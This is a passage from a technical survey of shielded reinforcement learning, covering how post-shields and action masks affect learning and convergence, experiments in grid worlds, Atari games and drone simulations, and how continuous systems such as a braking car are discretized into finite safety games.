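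Q-learning can learn from actions it didn't choose, so it can easily credit the reward to the action the shield substituted. This is harder for PPO, because its updates depend on how likely its own policy was to choose the action. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) notes that a post-shield works with any learning algorithm but can bias what the algorithm learns.

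### Why the shield has to stay on

Both methods require the shield to remain active after training. If the agent has credited north with the reward for east, the finished policy may keep proposing north next to the building, and without the shield the drone would crash. Penalties make unsafe proposals less attractive, but Alshiekh and colleagues point out that they don't guarantee that the final policy will make none. The agent may have visited some states too rarely to learn which actions the shield rejects there.

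A mask creates a similar dependence. The agent never tries the forbidden actions, so training gives it no direct evidence about how bad they are. If someone removes the mask, the agent may choose one of them because the network happens to give it a high score.

Könighofer and colleagues see part of this dependence as an advantage. The agent doesn't have to learn anything that the shield enforces, so engineers can use a simpler reward function, which may speed up training. But a policy trained this way can be more dangerous without its shield than one that learned about collisions from experience.

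### When learning still converges

Some algorithms, such as Q-learning with a table of values, provably converge to an optimal policy on any finite MDP if they try every action in every state often enough and adjust their estimates at a suitable rate. Alshiekh and colleagues extend these convergence guarantees to shielded learning by treating the shield as part of the environment. Together they form a product MDP whose states are pairs $(s,g)$ of an environment state and a shield state.

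Suppose the agent proposes $a$ in state $(s,g)$, and the post-shield executes $b = \lambda_{\text{post}}(g, f(s), a)$, which equals $a$ if the proposal is safe. The product MDP then has the transition probabilities and rewards

$$
P'\big((s,g),a,(s',g')\big) =
\begin{cases}
P(s,b,s') & \text{if } g' = \delta(g,f(s),b),\\
0 & \text{otherwise,}
\end{cases}
\qquad
R'\big((s,g),a,(s',g')\big) = R(s,b,s').
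$$

With a pre-shield, only the safe actions are available in $(s,g)$, and $b$ always equals $a$. In both cases the result is an ordinary MDP, in which "north" moves the drone east in some cells, so any algorithm that converges on every finite MDP converges on this one.

The formula for $R'$ matches the second way of crediting, since a rejected proposal earns the reward of its substitute. Penalties change the reward function, but they leave the best achievable return the same if a penalized proposal always earns less than its substitute would, because the agent can avoid every penalty by proposing the substitute itself.

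The convergence argument has two conditions. First, the shield must not change over time. It may choose a substitute at random, but only from a fixed distribution for each combination of environment state, shield state and proposal. Könighofer and colleagues also describe a shield that tightens its risk threshold when the agent approaches unsafe regions and relaxes it as the agent improves. The argument doesn't apply while that threshold keeps changing.

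The other condition is that the agent must see the shield's state. Suppose the water tank is half full, the valve is open, and the agent sees only these two facts. If it proposes closing the valve, the valve closes only if it has been open for at least three seconds. The same action in the same visible situation can then have different results depending on the past, which an MDP doesn't allow. The agent needs the shield's state to tell the two cases apart.

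Alshiekh and colleagues identify a case where the agent doesn't need to see its shield's state. If the rule applies to each moment separately and the latest observation determines the state of the abstraction, the environment's state already contains everything the shield uses. An example is a drone whose only rule is to stay out of certain cells.

Convergence also means only that the agent finds the best policy the shield permits. If the highest reward lies beyond a risky gap that the shield blocks, the agent will never collect it. Deep learning generally lacks such convergence proofs even without a shield, so the evidence there has to come from experiments.

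### The first learning experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested post-shields on several small simulated tasks, and added a pre-shield for the car:

| Task | Learning method | Time to compute the shield | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 grid with bombs | Q-learning | 2 s | No violations and faster learning |
| 15×9 grid with a moving opponent | Q-learning | 0.6 s | No violations, but only one version found the best path |
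| Car driving around a block | Deep Q-learning | 2 s | No crashes and faster learning |
| Seaquest | Deep Q-learning | not reported | No violations and about the same score |
| Water tank | Q-learning and SARSA | under 1 s | Same final policy quality, reached much sooner |

SARSA is a relative of Q-learning that evaluates the action the agent will actually take next instead of the best one.

In the grids, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order without hitting a wall or the opponent. In the smaller grid, it also could not stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. An unshielded robot with a large penalty for unsafe actions never reached the highest reward, but a shielded robot and an unshielded one with a smaller penalty both did.

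The car moved 3 pixels per step in a 480-by-480-pixel world and could turn at most 7.5 degrees at a time. The only information its shield needed was which sides had a wall less than 60 pixels away. The unshielded car improved during training but was still crashing at the end.

In Seaquest, the rule forbade the submarine to run out of oxygen or to surface with plenty of oxygen and no rescued divers. The agent saw only the screen, while the shield read the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers from the simulator's internal state. A shield for a real submarine would have to get this information from sensors.

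The conference version of the paper uses Pac-Man where the longer version uses Seaquest. The shielded Pac-Man player cleared the maze from the first episode onwards. In the conference version, Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield improved learning in all their tests. In the longer version, they claim only that shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones. They don't report the number of training runs behind each curve in either version.

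The experiment on the larger grid also compared the two ways of crediting. Only the robot that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best path. Robots that received penalties, or proposed only one action per step, settled on longer paths. Since suitable penalties don't change the best achievable return, this difference may arise because training lasted only 100 episodes.

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite about penalties. In simulations of an inverted pendulum and a quadrotor drone, their safety check kept each system within a precomputed set of states from which it could stay safe, much like a winning region. They compared replacing an unsafe action with a safe one, moving it to the nearest safe action, and masking. All three methods prevented every violation. Replacement performed best on average over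 five learning algorithms, and a penalty for each intervention improved training further. Both this result and the earlier one come from a few simulated tasks, so engineers who use a post-shield have good reason to try training with and without penalties.

### Drones, wind and lava

Könighofer and colleagues used masked PPO in two drone simulations. In the first, a drone delivered packages while avoiding buildings and a second drone. They built the shield on the assumption that the second drone would try to cause a collision, so the shield's guarantee held however that drone behaved. The agent received a reward for reaching the goal, a penalty for each violation and a small penalty for every step.

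The shielded agent never caused a collision and, averaged over five runs, reached a high reward in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid the other drone and earned a similar reward. Könighofer and colleagues attribute the faster training to the shield handling collision avoidance, the hardest part of the task.

In the second simulation, the wind blew in a given direction in each cell and had a 5% chance of displacing the drone. The probabilistic shields looked 20 steps ahead, with risk thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05.

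| Agent | Route it learned | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | Shortest path, through a narrow gap | Most violations |
| Threshold 0.05 or 0.03 | Between the buildings, slightly further from the walls | Fastest, with the highest reward |
| Threshold 0 | A long detour around the buildings | Lower final reward |

Lower thresholds led to fewer violations. Reward was low at threshold 0 because the shield forbids the shorter routes. The unshielded agent could have flown any route that the shielded agents flew, so its result needs another explanation. The agent had either not found the best policy or kept losing reward through collisions.

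Pranger and Könighofer set out to make such experiments easier to run. Their Python library, TempestPy, connects TEMPEST to Gymnasium, a standard interface between learning algorithms and simulated environments. They also extended Minigrid, a popular collection of small grid worlds, with slippery tiles, unreliable controls and moving opponents. In this extension, called MiniGridSafe, shielding an agent takes three steps:

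1. A function translates the grid world into a formal model. The model is an MDP if the agent is alone and a game if there are opponents.
2. TempestPy calculates the risk of every action in every state. It does this once, before training, and an engineer then chooses the highest acceptable risk.
3. A wrapper around the environment supplies the resulting mask to the learning algorithm at each step.

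For any other environment, the engineer has to write the model by hand, along with a function that translates the agent's observations into states of the model. TempestPy also stores every state individually, which limits it to small environments.

Pranger and Könighofer demonstrated the workflow in two grid worlds, again with masked PPO and averages over five runs. In the first, the agent crossed slippery tiles next to lava, with a 0.1 probability of slipping in the direction of each tile's slope. It earned 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the lava. One shield limited the risk of ever reaching the lava to 0.01 for each action, and the other limited it to 0.001. With either shield, the agent earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell into the lava. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

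In the second world, an opponent patrolled a fixed route, and the agent lost 0.01 reward per step and 1 if the opponent caught it. The shield allowed no risk and assumed the opponent could move in the most harmful way. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal while avoiding the opponent. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent reliably, so the number of catches rose steadily and the reward stayed low.

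### Looking ahead in Atari games

A safety game requires a model of the environment, and for most Atari games nobody has written one. Each game's rules are hidden in its program code, but an emulator can run that code. Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, used the emulator to look ahead. They wrote 42 safety properties for 31 games, such as not letting the gun overheat in the shooting game Assault, and tested six trained agents. All six violated 24 of the properties, and only 4 properties held for every agent.

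This shield saves the current state of the game and tries out future moves in the emulator up to a fixed number of steps ahead. It then picks the agent's highest-ranked action that begins a safe path of that length. If no such path exists, it allows the agent's original choice.

This search has no opponent. Each game in the tests ran deterministically after the start, so finding one safe path was enough. The shield doesn't compute a winning region, so a path that looks safe may end in a dangerous state.

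The full version of the paper, which counts 43 properties, tests a bound of five steps on two of the agents, with 30 different starts for each property. The shield fixed all the "shallow" properties, whose violations an agent can avoid by acting differently at most ten frames beforehand. But one agent violated 26 properties in every run, with or without the shield. In the bowling game, for example, the agent throws the ball hundreds of frames before it misses every pin.

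A longer bound quickly requires too much computation. With 18 possible actions, there are already $18^5$, or about 1.9 million, five-step sequences. The shield saves time by testing the agent's own plan first and searching for alternatives only if that plan is unsafe.

The shield was added after training, so these results don't show how it would affect learning. The shielded agents earned only slightly more reward on average, which suggests that training had left so many violations because the agents had little incentive to learn these properties.

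*Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) moves the look-ahead into training. Its agent learns a model of the game from experience, and the shield simulates the near future in this model rather than in the emulator. If the shield predicts a violation, a separate policy trained to avoid violations takes over. Because the learned model can be wrong, the method gives only bounds on the probability that the shield predicts a violation correctly.

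### Faster learning or lost exploration?

Könighofer and colleagues explain how a shield could help or hinder learning. It keeps the agent away from unsafe states, so the agent gathers more experience in safe ones. This helps most when rewards are rare and a crash would end the attempt before the agent reaches any. But visiting unsafe states can help an agent understand its task and generalize to new situations. A restrictive shield may keep the agent from finding the best policy, and a post-shield can slow exploration by overriding the agent's actions.

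In most of the experiments above, the shielded agents learned faster, but they also started with more information. The shields for Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds came from exact models, and MiniGridSafe generates its models directly from the environment. The unshielded agents had to discover the same hazards through collisions. The comparisons therefore show that knowing the hazards in advance helps, but not whether a shield uses this knowledge better than other methods would.

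In a world this small, an engineer with an exact model and a known reward function could compute the best policy without learning. A shield is more useful for tasks that are too complex to model in full. Seaquest is closer to such a task than the grids are, but the shield made no difference to the score there.

Using only five runs also limits the conclusions. They are enough to reveal a large difference, such as that between an agent that avoids an opponent and one that keeps getting caught, but are less reliable for ranking similar shields, such as those with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05.

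### Beyond simulated worlds

All these learning experiments took place in simulation. Könighofer and colleagues write that researchers first applied shielded learning to computer games and have only recently turned to robotics and autonomous driving. They describe this work as the first steps towards real-world use. Pranger and Könighofer observed in 2026 that even reinforcement learning researchers had rarely applied shielding. They blame the lack of convenient software and the expertise needed to write formal models. Their library addresses the lack of software, but users still need that expertise outside MiniGridSafe.

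Temporal-logic rules can also apply to language-model agents, which act by calling tools such as a file system or an email program. Like Schneider's monitor, a filter that only checks each proposed call against the rule and the previous calls does not solve a game. Such a filter is enough if it can always refuse a call without causing harm, but not if one call creates an obligation for later. Suppose an agent may take a database offline but must restore it within ten minutes. The filter would allow the shutdown even if restarting the database could take fifteen minutes. To block the shutdown, it would need to model how the database can respond and solve a game against that model.

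## What is lost when continuous motion is cut into a finite game?

Könighofer and colleagues explain shields for environments that have finitely many states and change in discrete time steps. A real car's speed and position can take any value in a range, and both change continuously. To use the fixed-point algorithm, engineers divide each range into cells, as Alshiekh and colleagues did with the water level, and let one game state represent every real state in a cell. This loses precision, sometimes so much that no winning state remains.

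### When is the finite game sound?

Like any abstraction, the game has to include everything the real system can do. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, define the moves between cells by the rule

$$C \xrightarrow{a} C' \iff \text{some state } s \in C \text{ has } \delta(s,a) \cap C' \neq \emptyset ,$$

where $\delta(s,a)$ is the set of states that the system can reach from $s$ in one time step under action $a$. The system picks the action, and the environment picks any cell $C'$ that the rule allows. A cell counts as safe only if every state in it is safe. If the system can win from a cell, the shield can offer the same list of safe actions in every real state inside that cell.

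An extra transition only makes the shield more restrictive, but a missing one can make it allow an action that leads to a crash. An engineer who can't compute the successors exactly must therefore include too many rather than too few.

The rule also covers only the moments when the system makes a decision. To guarantee that the rule holds throughout the motion, one must also show that it holds between decisions.

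### Carrying a strategy back to the real system

Control theorists link a real system to its finite model with a relation $Q$, which assigns to each real state $x$ the cells that represent it, usually those that contain $x$, as in *Quantitative Implementation Strategies for Safety Controllers* (2017). Let $F_1(x,u)$ be the real successors of $x$ under action $u$, and $F_2(C,u)$ the successors of cell $C$ in the game.

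The older relation is the *alternating simulation*. It requires that for every state $x$ in a cell $C$ and every action $u_2$ of the game, the real system has some action $u_1$ such that

$$Q(x') \cap F_2(C,u_2) \neq \emptyset \quad \text{for every } x' \in F_1(x,u_1).$$

*Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (Reissig, Weber and Rungger, 2015) points out two practical problems with it. First, the real action $u_1$ may depend on the exact state $x$, so the controller can't always choose it from the cell alone. For a shield, "brake" in the game might stand for a different pedal position at every exact speed. Second, when cells overlap, a real state can belong to several of them, but only one of these has to be a successor in the game. The controller must keep track of which one it is by running the finite model, which may have millions of states, alongside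 the real system.

Their *feedback refinement relation* avoids both problems. It requires that every action available in $C$ is also available in $x$, and that

$$Q\big(F_1(x,u)\big) \subseteq F_2(C,u).$$

The real system and the game now use the same action, and every cell that contains a real successor must be a successor in the game. *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (2017) describes this as a special case of alternating simulation. With such a relation, the shield measures the state, looks up its cell and reads off the safe actions. Reissig and colleagues prove that the relation is sufficient for this arrangement to work, and necessary if it is to work for every controller designed on the finite model.

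Imprecise sensors can make the lookup ambiguous. If a speedometer can be wrong by 0.1 m/s and shows 9.52 m/s, the true speed may lie on either side of a cell boundary at 9.5 m/s, so the shield should allow only actions that are safe in both cells. Reissig and colleagues give an example in which an engineer adds the measurement error to the model's transitions instead, and the resulting controller fails.

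### A braking car

Suppose a car drives towards a wall at up to 10 m/s. Its brakes slow it by 5 m/s², and the controller decides every 0.1 seconds. The true stopping distance from top speed is

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{10^2}{2 \times 5} = 10 \text{ m},$$

and the car needs 2 seconds, or 20 steps, to stop.

An engineer first tries speed cells that are 1 m/s wide. Each braking step takes 0.5 m/s off the speed, so a car at 9.8 m/s slows to 9.3 and is still in the cell from 9 to 10. The game records only the cell, so at the next step the environment may treat the speed as 9.8 m/s again. It can repeat this forever, so the car keeps braking but never leaves the cell, and the distance to the wall keeps shrinking. The same happens in the lowest cell, where a car can slow from 0.8 to 0.3 m/s. The system therefore loses from every state, however far away the wall is, and smaller distance cells don't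 help.

Speed cells 0.5 m/s wide solve this problem. Cell $k$ contains the speeds above $0.5(k-1)$ and up to $0.5k$ m/s, so braking always moves the car from cell $k$ to cell $k-1$. Standstill needs its own cell, because if it shared the lowest one, the environment player could choose after every step to have the car still rolling slowly.

The distance cells add an error of their own. A braking step that starts in speed cell $k$ covers at most

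$$0.1 \times 0.5k - \tfrac12 \times 5 \times 0.1^2 = 0.05k - 0.025 \text{ m}.$$

The car travels exactly 10 m over all 20 braking steps. But with distance cells of 1 m, the environment can place the car at the near edge of its cell at each step, so that any movement takes it into the next one. Even the last braking step, which covers at most 2.5 cm, counts as a full metre. The 20 steps therefore use up 20 cells, and the game requires 20 m.

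With distance cells of 0.1 m, the first braking step covers up to 0.975 m, which rounds up to 10 cells. The second step also takes 10 cells, the next two take 9 each, and so on down to 1 for each of the last two. The total is $2 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 10) = 110$ cells, or 11 m. A quick estimate that adds one cell of error per step gives $10 + 20 \times 0.1 = 12$ m, which is slightly too high. The last column of the table gives the number of cells for a 100 m road.

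| Distance cell | Cells used while braking | Distance required | Cells in the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 20 | 20 m | 2,100 |
| 0.1 m | 110 | 11 m | 21,000 |
| 0.01 m | 1,010 | 10.1 m | 210,000 |

These results depend on brakes that match the grid exactly. If the brakes manage only 4.9 m/s², each step reduces speed by 0.49 m/s. A car at 10 m/s slows to 9.51 m/s and stays in its cell, so only a stationary car is safe in the game. With speed cells of 0.1 m/s, the car is guaranteed to drop only four cells per step in the game, or 0.4 m/s. The game then requires about 12.4 m to stop, before any rounding of the distance, although the true stopping distance is 10.2 m.

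*Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers* (2026) uses the sets that the fixed-point algorithm generates to compute a margin, which is how much disturbance a finished controller tolerates. A controller designed without accounting for disturbances can then run on the disturbed system as long as the disturbances stay within the margin.

### How fast the grid grows

The car has two variables. A drone's position and velocity in three dimensions make six, and dividing each into 100 intervals gives a grid of $100^6 = 10^{12}$ cells. A table with one bit for each of four actions in every cell would take 500 GB. Halving the cell width in every dimension would make the table 64 times larger.

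The computation must also find the successors of every cell under every action. Reissig and colleagues simulate the motion from the midpoint of the cell and then enlarge the result. If $r$ is half the width of the cell in each dimension and $\tau$ is the time step, they enlarge it on each side by

$$\rho_u = e^{\tau L_u}\, r + \Big(\int_0^{\tau} e^{s L_u}\, ds\Big)\, w .$$

For action $u$, the matrix $L_u$ bounds how strongly each variable's rate of change depends on the others, and $w$ bounds the disturbances. In the car example, the first term means that two cars whose speeds differ by 0.25 m/s can drift 2.5 cm further apart in one step.

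One test used a simulated vehicle that had to patrol between two places in a maze. Its two position coordinates and its heading were divided into $51 \times 51 \times 35 = 91{,}035$ cells. The model had 37,266,181 transitions, which took 2.25 seconds to compute, and solving the game took another 0.54 seconds. A simpler version of the bound, which used the same matrix for every action, produced 43,288,873 transitions, only 16% more, but the game no longer had a solution.

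A fine enough grid exists in many cases. *Robust Decidability of Sampled-Data Control of Nonlinear Systems with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) proves that if a control strategy that tolerates small disturbances exists, one can be found using a sufficiently fine discretization. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the computation will be practical at that resolution.

The usual remedies reduce the number of variables or cells. Each local shield in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, for example, uses only the variables its agent observes. Other researchers layer several grids and use the fine ones only where the coarse ones fail. Methods that keep the variables real-valued need no grid.

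### Violations between two time steps

Suppose a drone flies at 20 m/s and its shield checks its position every 0.1 seconds. The drone covers 2 m between checks, so it could be in front of a thin wall at one check and behind it at the next. Every position in the game would be safe, even though the drone had flown into the wall. The braking car doesn't have this problem because it only moves towards the wall, so if it passes the wall between two steps, its distance is negative at the next one.

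*Computing finite abstractions with robustness margins via local reachable set over-approximation* (2015) notes that a strategy for the finite model gives guarantees only for the sampled states, and it adds a safety margin to compensate. *Compositional Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis for Continuous-Time Systems* (2016) likewise enlarges the forbidden regions in the temporal-logic formula and shrinks those the system must reach, so that a path that is safe at the samples is also safe between them.

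*Scalable and Approximation-free Symbolic Control for Unknown Euler-Lagrange Systems* (2025) uses the margin

$$\delta = \frac{\bar u h}{2} + \eta ,$$

where $\bar u$ is the largest control input, $h$ is the time between samples and $\eta$ describes the coarseness of the grid. If the input is a velocity, the first term is easy to explain. Every moment lies within $h/2$ of some sample, and in that time the system can move at most $\bar u h/2$. For a drone with a top speed of 20 m/s, $h = 0.1$ s and $\eta = 0.2$ m, the margin is 1.2 m. The shield then treats every building as 1.2 m larger on each side, so it closes any gap narrower than 2.4 m.

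Shorter time steps reduce this margin but require a finer grid. If the controller chooses an action every 0.01 seconds, the car loses only 0.05 m/s per braking step, so the speed cells must be ten times narrower. The car also takes 200 steps to stop, and each step uses up at least one distance cell. With 0.1 m distance cells, the game therefore requires 20 m again instead of 11 m. Returning to 11 m requires 1 cm distance cells, which, together with the narrower speed cells, give the grid about a hundred times as many cells as before.

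### Estimating the successors by simulation

For many systems, computing a set of successors guaranteed to include every possible one is slow or impossible. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues study systems that combine continuous motion with sudden jumps. Their main example is a bouncing ball that a player must keep in motion. At each bounce, the ball keeps between 85% and 97% of its speed. Every 0.1 seconds, the player decides whether to hit the ball downwards, which works only if the ball is at least 4 m high. The ball counts as dead when its height is at most 1 cm and its speed is at most 1 m/s.

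Whether one cell can lead to another is decidable for this ball, but the general procedure may take doubly exponential time. The problem is undecidable for motion that involves functions such as sines. Brorholt and colleagues therefore estimate each cell's successors. They place $n$ evenly spaced points along each dimension of the cell, simulate one time step from every point, and record the cells where the simulations end. If the motion is partly random, they also sample the random values or use the worst one.

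They compared this with JuliaReach, which computes a set guaranteed to contain all real successors. They tested the sampled shields by letting an agent choose actions at random for a million episodes.

| Cells | Method | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900,000 | Sampling, 4 points per cell | 1 min 50 s | Violation found |
| 900,000 | Sampling, 16 points per cell | 2 min 14 s | No violation found |
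| 3.6 million | Sampling, 16 points per cell | 19 min | No violation found |
| 3.6 million | JuliaReach, coarser time steps | 24 h 30 min | No strategy from the starting state |
| 3.6 million | JuliaReach, finer time steps | 41 h 5 min | Safe by construction |

The sampled shield took less than a hundredth of the time to produce, and a plot of the two 3.6-million-cell shields shows that they largely agree. Sampling also produced shields for a car that follows another car, a voltage converter and an oil pump. The slowest of these took 5 hours and 23 minutes.

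The sampled shield, however, is not proven safe. Simulations can miss a possible successor state but never add a false one, so their errors can only make the shield too permissive. Brorholt and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot give hard guarantees and report confidence intervals instead. For the car, the converter and the pump, they are 99% confident that at least 99.9995% of episodes are safe. For the ball they give 99.9999%, but a million episodes without a violation support only about 99.9995%, or roughly 5 unsafe episodes in a million.

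That figure applies to an agent that acts at random. Brorholt and colleagues chose one because a trained agent may have learned to avoid danger and so never test the shield. But a random agent doesn't look for gaps. If a missing transition lies next to a high reward, a learning agent could visit that spot in every episode.

A clean test can be misleading, as the voltage converter shows. On the coarsest grid, simulations from two points per dimension produced a shield, and a million episodes revealed no violation. With three or four points, the computation found more successors and showed that the game on that grid has no winning strategy from the starting state. The first shield existed only because the simulations had missed some transitions. The game therefore did not justify trusting the shield, though it may still have been harmless because the coarse grid is itself too pessimistic.

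Their definition of safety also applies only at the moments of decision. A ball that leaves the ground at 0.9 m/s after a bounce is dead at that instant by the definition. But if the bounce happens 0.02 seconds after one decision, the ball can be nearly 2 cm high at that decision and 4 cm high at the next, so the violation doesn't count.

*Uppaal Coshy* (2025) presents a later tool that synthesizes and compresses shields for such systems and still approximates successors by simulation.

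### Changing the coordinates

A grid works badly when the system moves diagonally across its cells. In 2024, Brorholt and colleagues showed this with a point that circles an obstacle in the middle of a square. The point never comes closer to the obstacle, so every state outside the obstacle is safe. But on a grid with 16 cells, each cell contains some state whose path leads into a cell already marked unsafe, so the fixed-point algorithm eventually marks every cell unsafe.

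They replaced the coordinates $x$ and $y$ with an angle and a radius. The radius is constant along a circle, so no cell outside the obstacle leads to a cell that touches it. A similarly coarse grid now gives a correct shield.

The method needs a function $f$ from the original states to the new coordinates. To find the successors of a new state $t$, it converts $t$ back, applies the original motion and converts the result:

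$$\delta_T(t,a) = f\big(\delta_S(f^{-1}(t),a)\big).$$

If $f$ maps several original states to the same coordinates $t$, then $f^{-1}(t)$ contains all of them. The shield must be safe for each, so merging states can make it more cautious but not unsafe. Brorholt and colleagues prove that a shield computed in the new coordinates also protects the original system. The proof assumes correct successors, but their experiments use the 2023 sampling method, so the gap in the guarantee remains.

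The braking car benefits from the same idea. Let

$$m = d - \frac{v^2}{10}$$

be the distance that would remain if the car braked fully from distance $d$ and speed $v$. Full braking leaves $m$ unchanged. With one cell boundary at $m = 0$, every cell above it is winning, because the car can brake and stay in the same range of $m$ until it stops. At top speed, the game requires exactly 10 m. This works even with the speed cells of 1 m/s that made the original game hopeless, because it no longer matters if the environment pretends that the car isn't slowing down. If the brakes are uncertain, the engineer can compute $m$ for the weakest possible brakes, and full braking then never reduces it.

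For the bouncing ball, Brorholt and colleagues used velocity and mechanical energy, which stays constant while the ball is in free fall. They also tested a cart that balances a pole and a satellite that has to avoid several obstacles.

| System | Original cells | New cells | Original time | New time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 176,400 | 27,300 | 2 min 41 s | 10 s |
| Bouncing ball | 520,000 | 650 | 19 min | 1.3 s |
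| Pole on a cart | 900 | 400 | 0.5 s | 0.2 s |

The 19 minutes match the time from the earlier experiment with 3.6 million cells, so part of the ball's speed-up may come from comparing against a finer grid. Brorholt and colleagues chose the grid sizes by eye so that plots of the two shields looked similar, and each shield in a pair allows some actions that the other blocks.

Choosing the coordinates takes insight into the system. Energy and height, for example, fail for the ball because they don't determine whether it is rising or falling. The resulting shield marks every cell unsafe. For the pole, Brorholt and colleagues knew of no useful quantity that stays constant, so they ran the fixed-point algorithm for only three rounds on a coarse grid to see roughly where the boundaries between safe and unsafe actions lie. They then fitted a cubic curve halfway between the upper and lower boundaries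 and measured the pole's angular velocity relative to that curve. They plan to turn these steps into a general method.

A less cautious shield can also help the agent. In the satellite model, the agent earns a reward for each destination it reaches. When it learned in the original coordinates, its return was 1.12 without a shield, 0.79 with the shield from the original grid and 1.50 with the new one. The original grid had closed off a large area around the central obstacle, which may explain the lowest return.

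### A short list of actions and a sharp boundary

The game also needs a finite list of actions. Reissig and colleagues' vehicle could move at any speed and steering angle within a range, but their model allowed only seven values of each, or 49 combinations. Leaving actions out doesn't weaken the guarantee, because it only gives the system fewer options, but it can shrink the winning region if the only safe action in some state is left out.

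An action can also be unsafe even when the actions on either side of it in the list are safe. In the satellite model, some states behind an obstacle allow the agent to move inwards or outwards but not straight ahead. A controller that outputs real numbers must therefore round its choice to a listed action before the shield can check it, and the shield can only replace that choice with another listed action. If a car needs to brake gently but the list contains only full braking and no braking, the shield brakes fully.

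The winning region also has a sharp boundary, so the shield can intervene abruptly. In the 2023 experiments, for example, when the oil pump is running and the tank is filling up, the shield lets the pump run until the last moment and then switches it off.

For the braking car, this means full speed followed by full braking. With distance cells of 1 m, the car may also switch rapidly between accelerating and braking. At 5 m/s, it travels about half a metre in one braking step, while the distance the game requires drops by a whole metre. After a step or two, the shield may therefore let the controller accelerate again, then make it brake shortly afterwards. The ride satisfies the safety rule, but the rule doesn't cover comfort or wear.

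Choosing better replacement actions only partly reduces the cost. In the car-following task, Brorholt and colleagues added a shield to an already trained controller and tried several ways of choosing among the safe replacements. Compared with a random choice, minimizing interventions reduced them by 15% but raised the cost by 4%, while minimizing the cost lowered it by 5% but led to 29% more interventions. Training the controller with the shield from the start lowered the cost by 39% relative to the random choice.

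## How are shields built for real-valued states and actions?

A shield that works with real numbers doesn't have to choose from a list of actions. It can return the safe action closest to the proposed one, an operation called projection. For a proposed action $a$ and a set $S$ of safe actions, the shield returns

$$a' = \arg\min_{b \in S} |b - a| .$$

Suppose a drone in a corridor has a wall 1.5 m ahead and another 1 m behind. Every 0.5 seconds it picks a velocity, which takes effect at once. If we ignore the drone's size, the safe velocities run from −2 to 3 m/s. If the controller proposes 1 m/s, the shield leaves it unchanged. If it proposes 4.2 m/s, the shield returns 3 m/s, the nearest safe velocity. A shield limited to −2, 0 and 2 m/s would return 2 m/s, changing the proposal by 2.2 m/s instead of 1.2.

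Projection can still cause jumps if the safe set has a gap. If a pillar ahead makes all headings between −10° and 10° unsafe, a proposal of 1° becomes 10° and a proposal of −1° becomes −10°. The harder problem is finding $S$ and making sure it is never empty.

### When a Boolean correction has no real solution

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) show in *Shield Synthesis for Real* that the shields of Bloem and colleagues can fail when every numerical condition is treated as an on-off signal, because the shield may choose truth values that no real numbers satisfy. For example, let $P$ stand for $x+y \le 1.53$, $Q$ for $x<1$ and $R$ for $y<1$. A Boolean shield may make $P$ true and both $Q$ and $R$ false. Then $x$ and $y$ are each at least 1, so their sum is at least 2, which violates $P$.

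The main example is a car engine, where $\mu$ is the relative error of the air-fuel ratio. The rules require $|\mu| < 0.2$ in power mode and $|\mu| < 0.02$ after a switch back to normal mode. Suppose the engine has just switched back and the error is 0.3. Both conditions are false, and the rules now require only the stricter one. To change as few signals as possible, a shield makes $|\mu| < 0.02$ true and leaves $|\mu| < 0.2$ false, but no value of $\mu$ satisfies that combination.

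Rejecting such a correction during operation and asking for another could take many rounds, and the shield must answer within the same time step. Wu and colleagues therefore rule out impossible corrections before operation by adding two automata to the safety game:

- The *feasibility automaton* tracks the shield's outputs. The shield loses if it outputs a combination that no real numbers satisfy.
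- The *relaxation automaton* tracks the inputs and the controller's outputs. If they form a combination that cannot occur, the shield wins, much as in the paradise state of the tank game. This covers contradictory conditions and violations of physics, such as time running backwards.

At each step, the resulting Boolean shield determines which conditions must hold, and a linear program finds values that satisfy them. Many values may qualify, and a jump from 0.19 to −0.19 would obey the power-mode rule but could disturb the rest of the car. The program therefore picks the value closest to the average of recent ones. To save time, the shield first extrapolates from the recent values and runs the linear program only if the result is not allowed. If the last three errors were 0.15, 0.17 and 0.19, a straight line predicts 0.21, which is not allowed in power mode, so the program returns the average,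 0.17.

Wu and colleagues tested 13 sets of rules from seven applications, including drones, cruise control and blood glucose control. Synthesis took at most 1.15 seconds. During operation, the shields took less than a microsecond when the controller's actions satisfied the rules and less than half a millisecond when they didn't. Extrapolation didn't always save time, since in four of the 13 cases it took longer than solving the linear program.

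In the engine test, the shield corrects the signal $\mu$ that other components read, but doesn't change the mixture in the engine. Wu and colleagues state that repairing the faulty system is not the goal. The rules also have to specify more than they would in a game with a model of the environment. For the water tank, they require the inflow to be on below a level of 4 and the outflow to be on above 93. These two thresholds are written into the rules here, whereas the fixed-point computation derived them from the flow rates.

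### Arithmetic inside the temporal rule

LTL modulo theories is an extension of LTL in which arithmetic constraints replace the on-off propositions. Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, build shields for its safety formulas. In their running example, the environment picks an integer $x$ at each step, and the system answers with an integer $y$:

$$G\big((x < 10 \to X(y > 9)) \;\land\; (x \ge 10 \to y \le x)\big).$$

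There are infinitely many inputs, but only three kinds of input matter, because the rule compares $x$ only with 10 and $y$ only with 9 and $x$:

| Input | Ranges from which the system can choose $y$ |
|---|---|
| $x \ge 10$ | $y \le 9$, or $10 \le y \le x$, or $y > x$ |
| $x = 9$ | $y \le 9$, or $y \ge 10$ |
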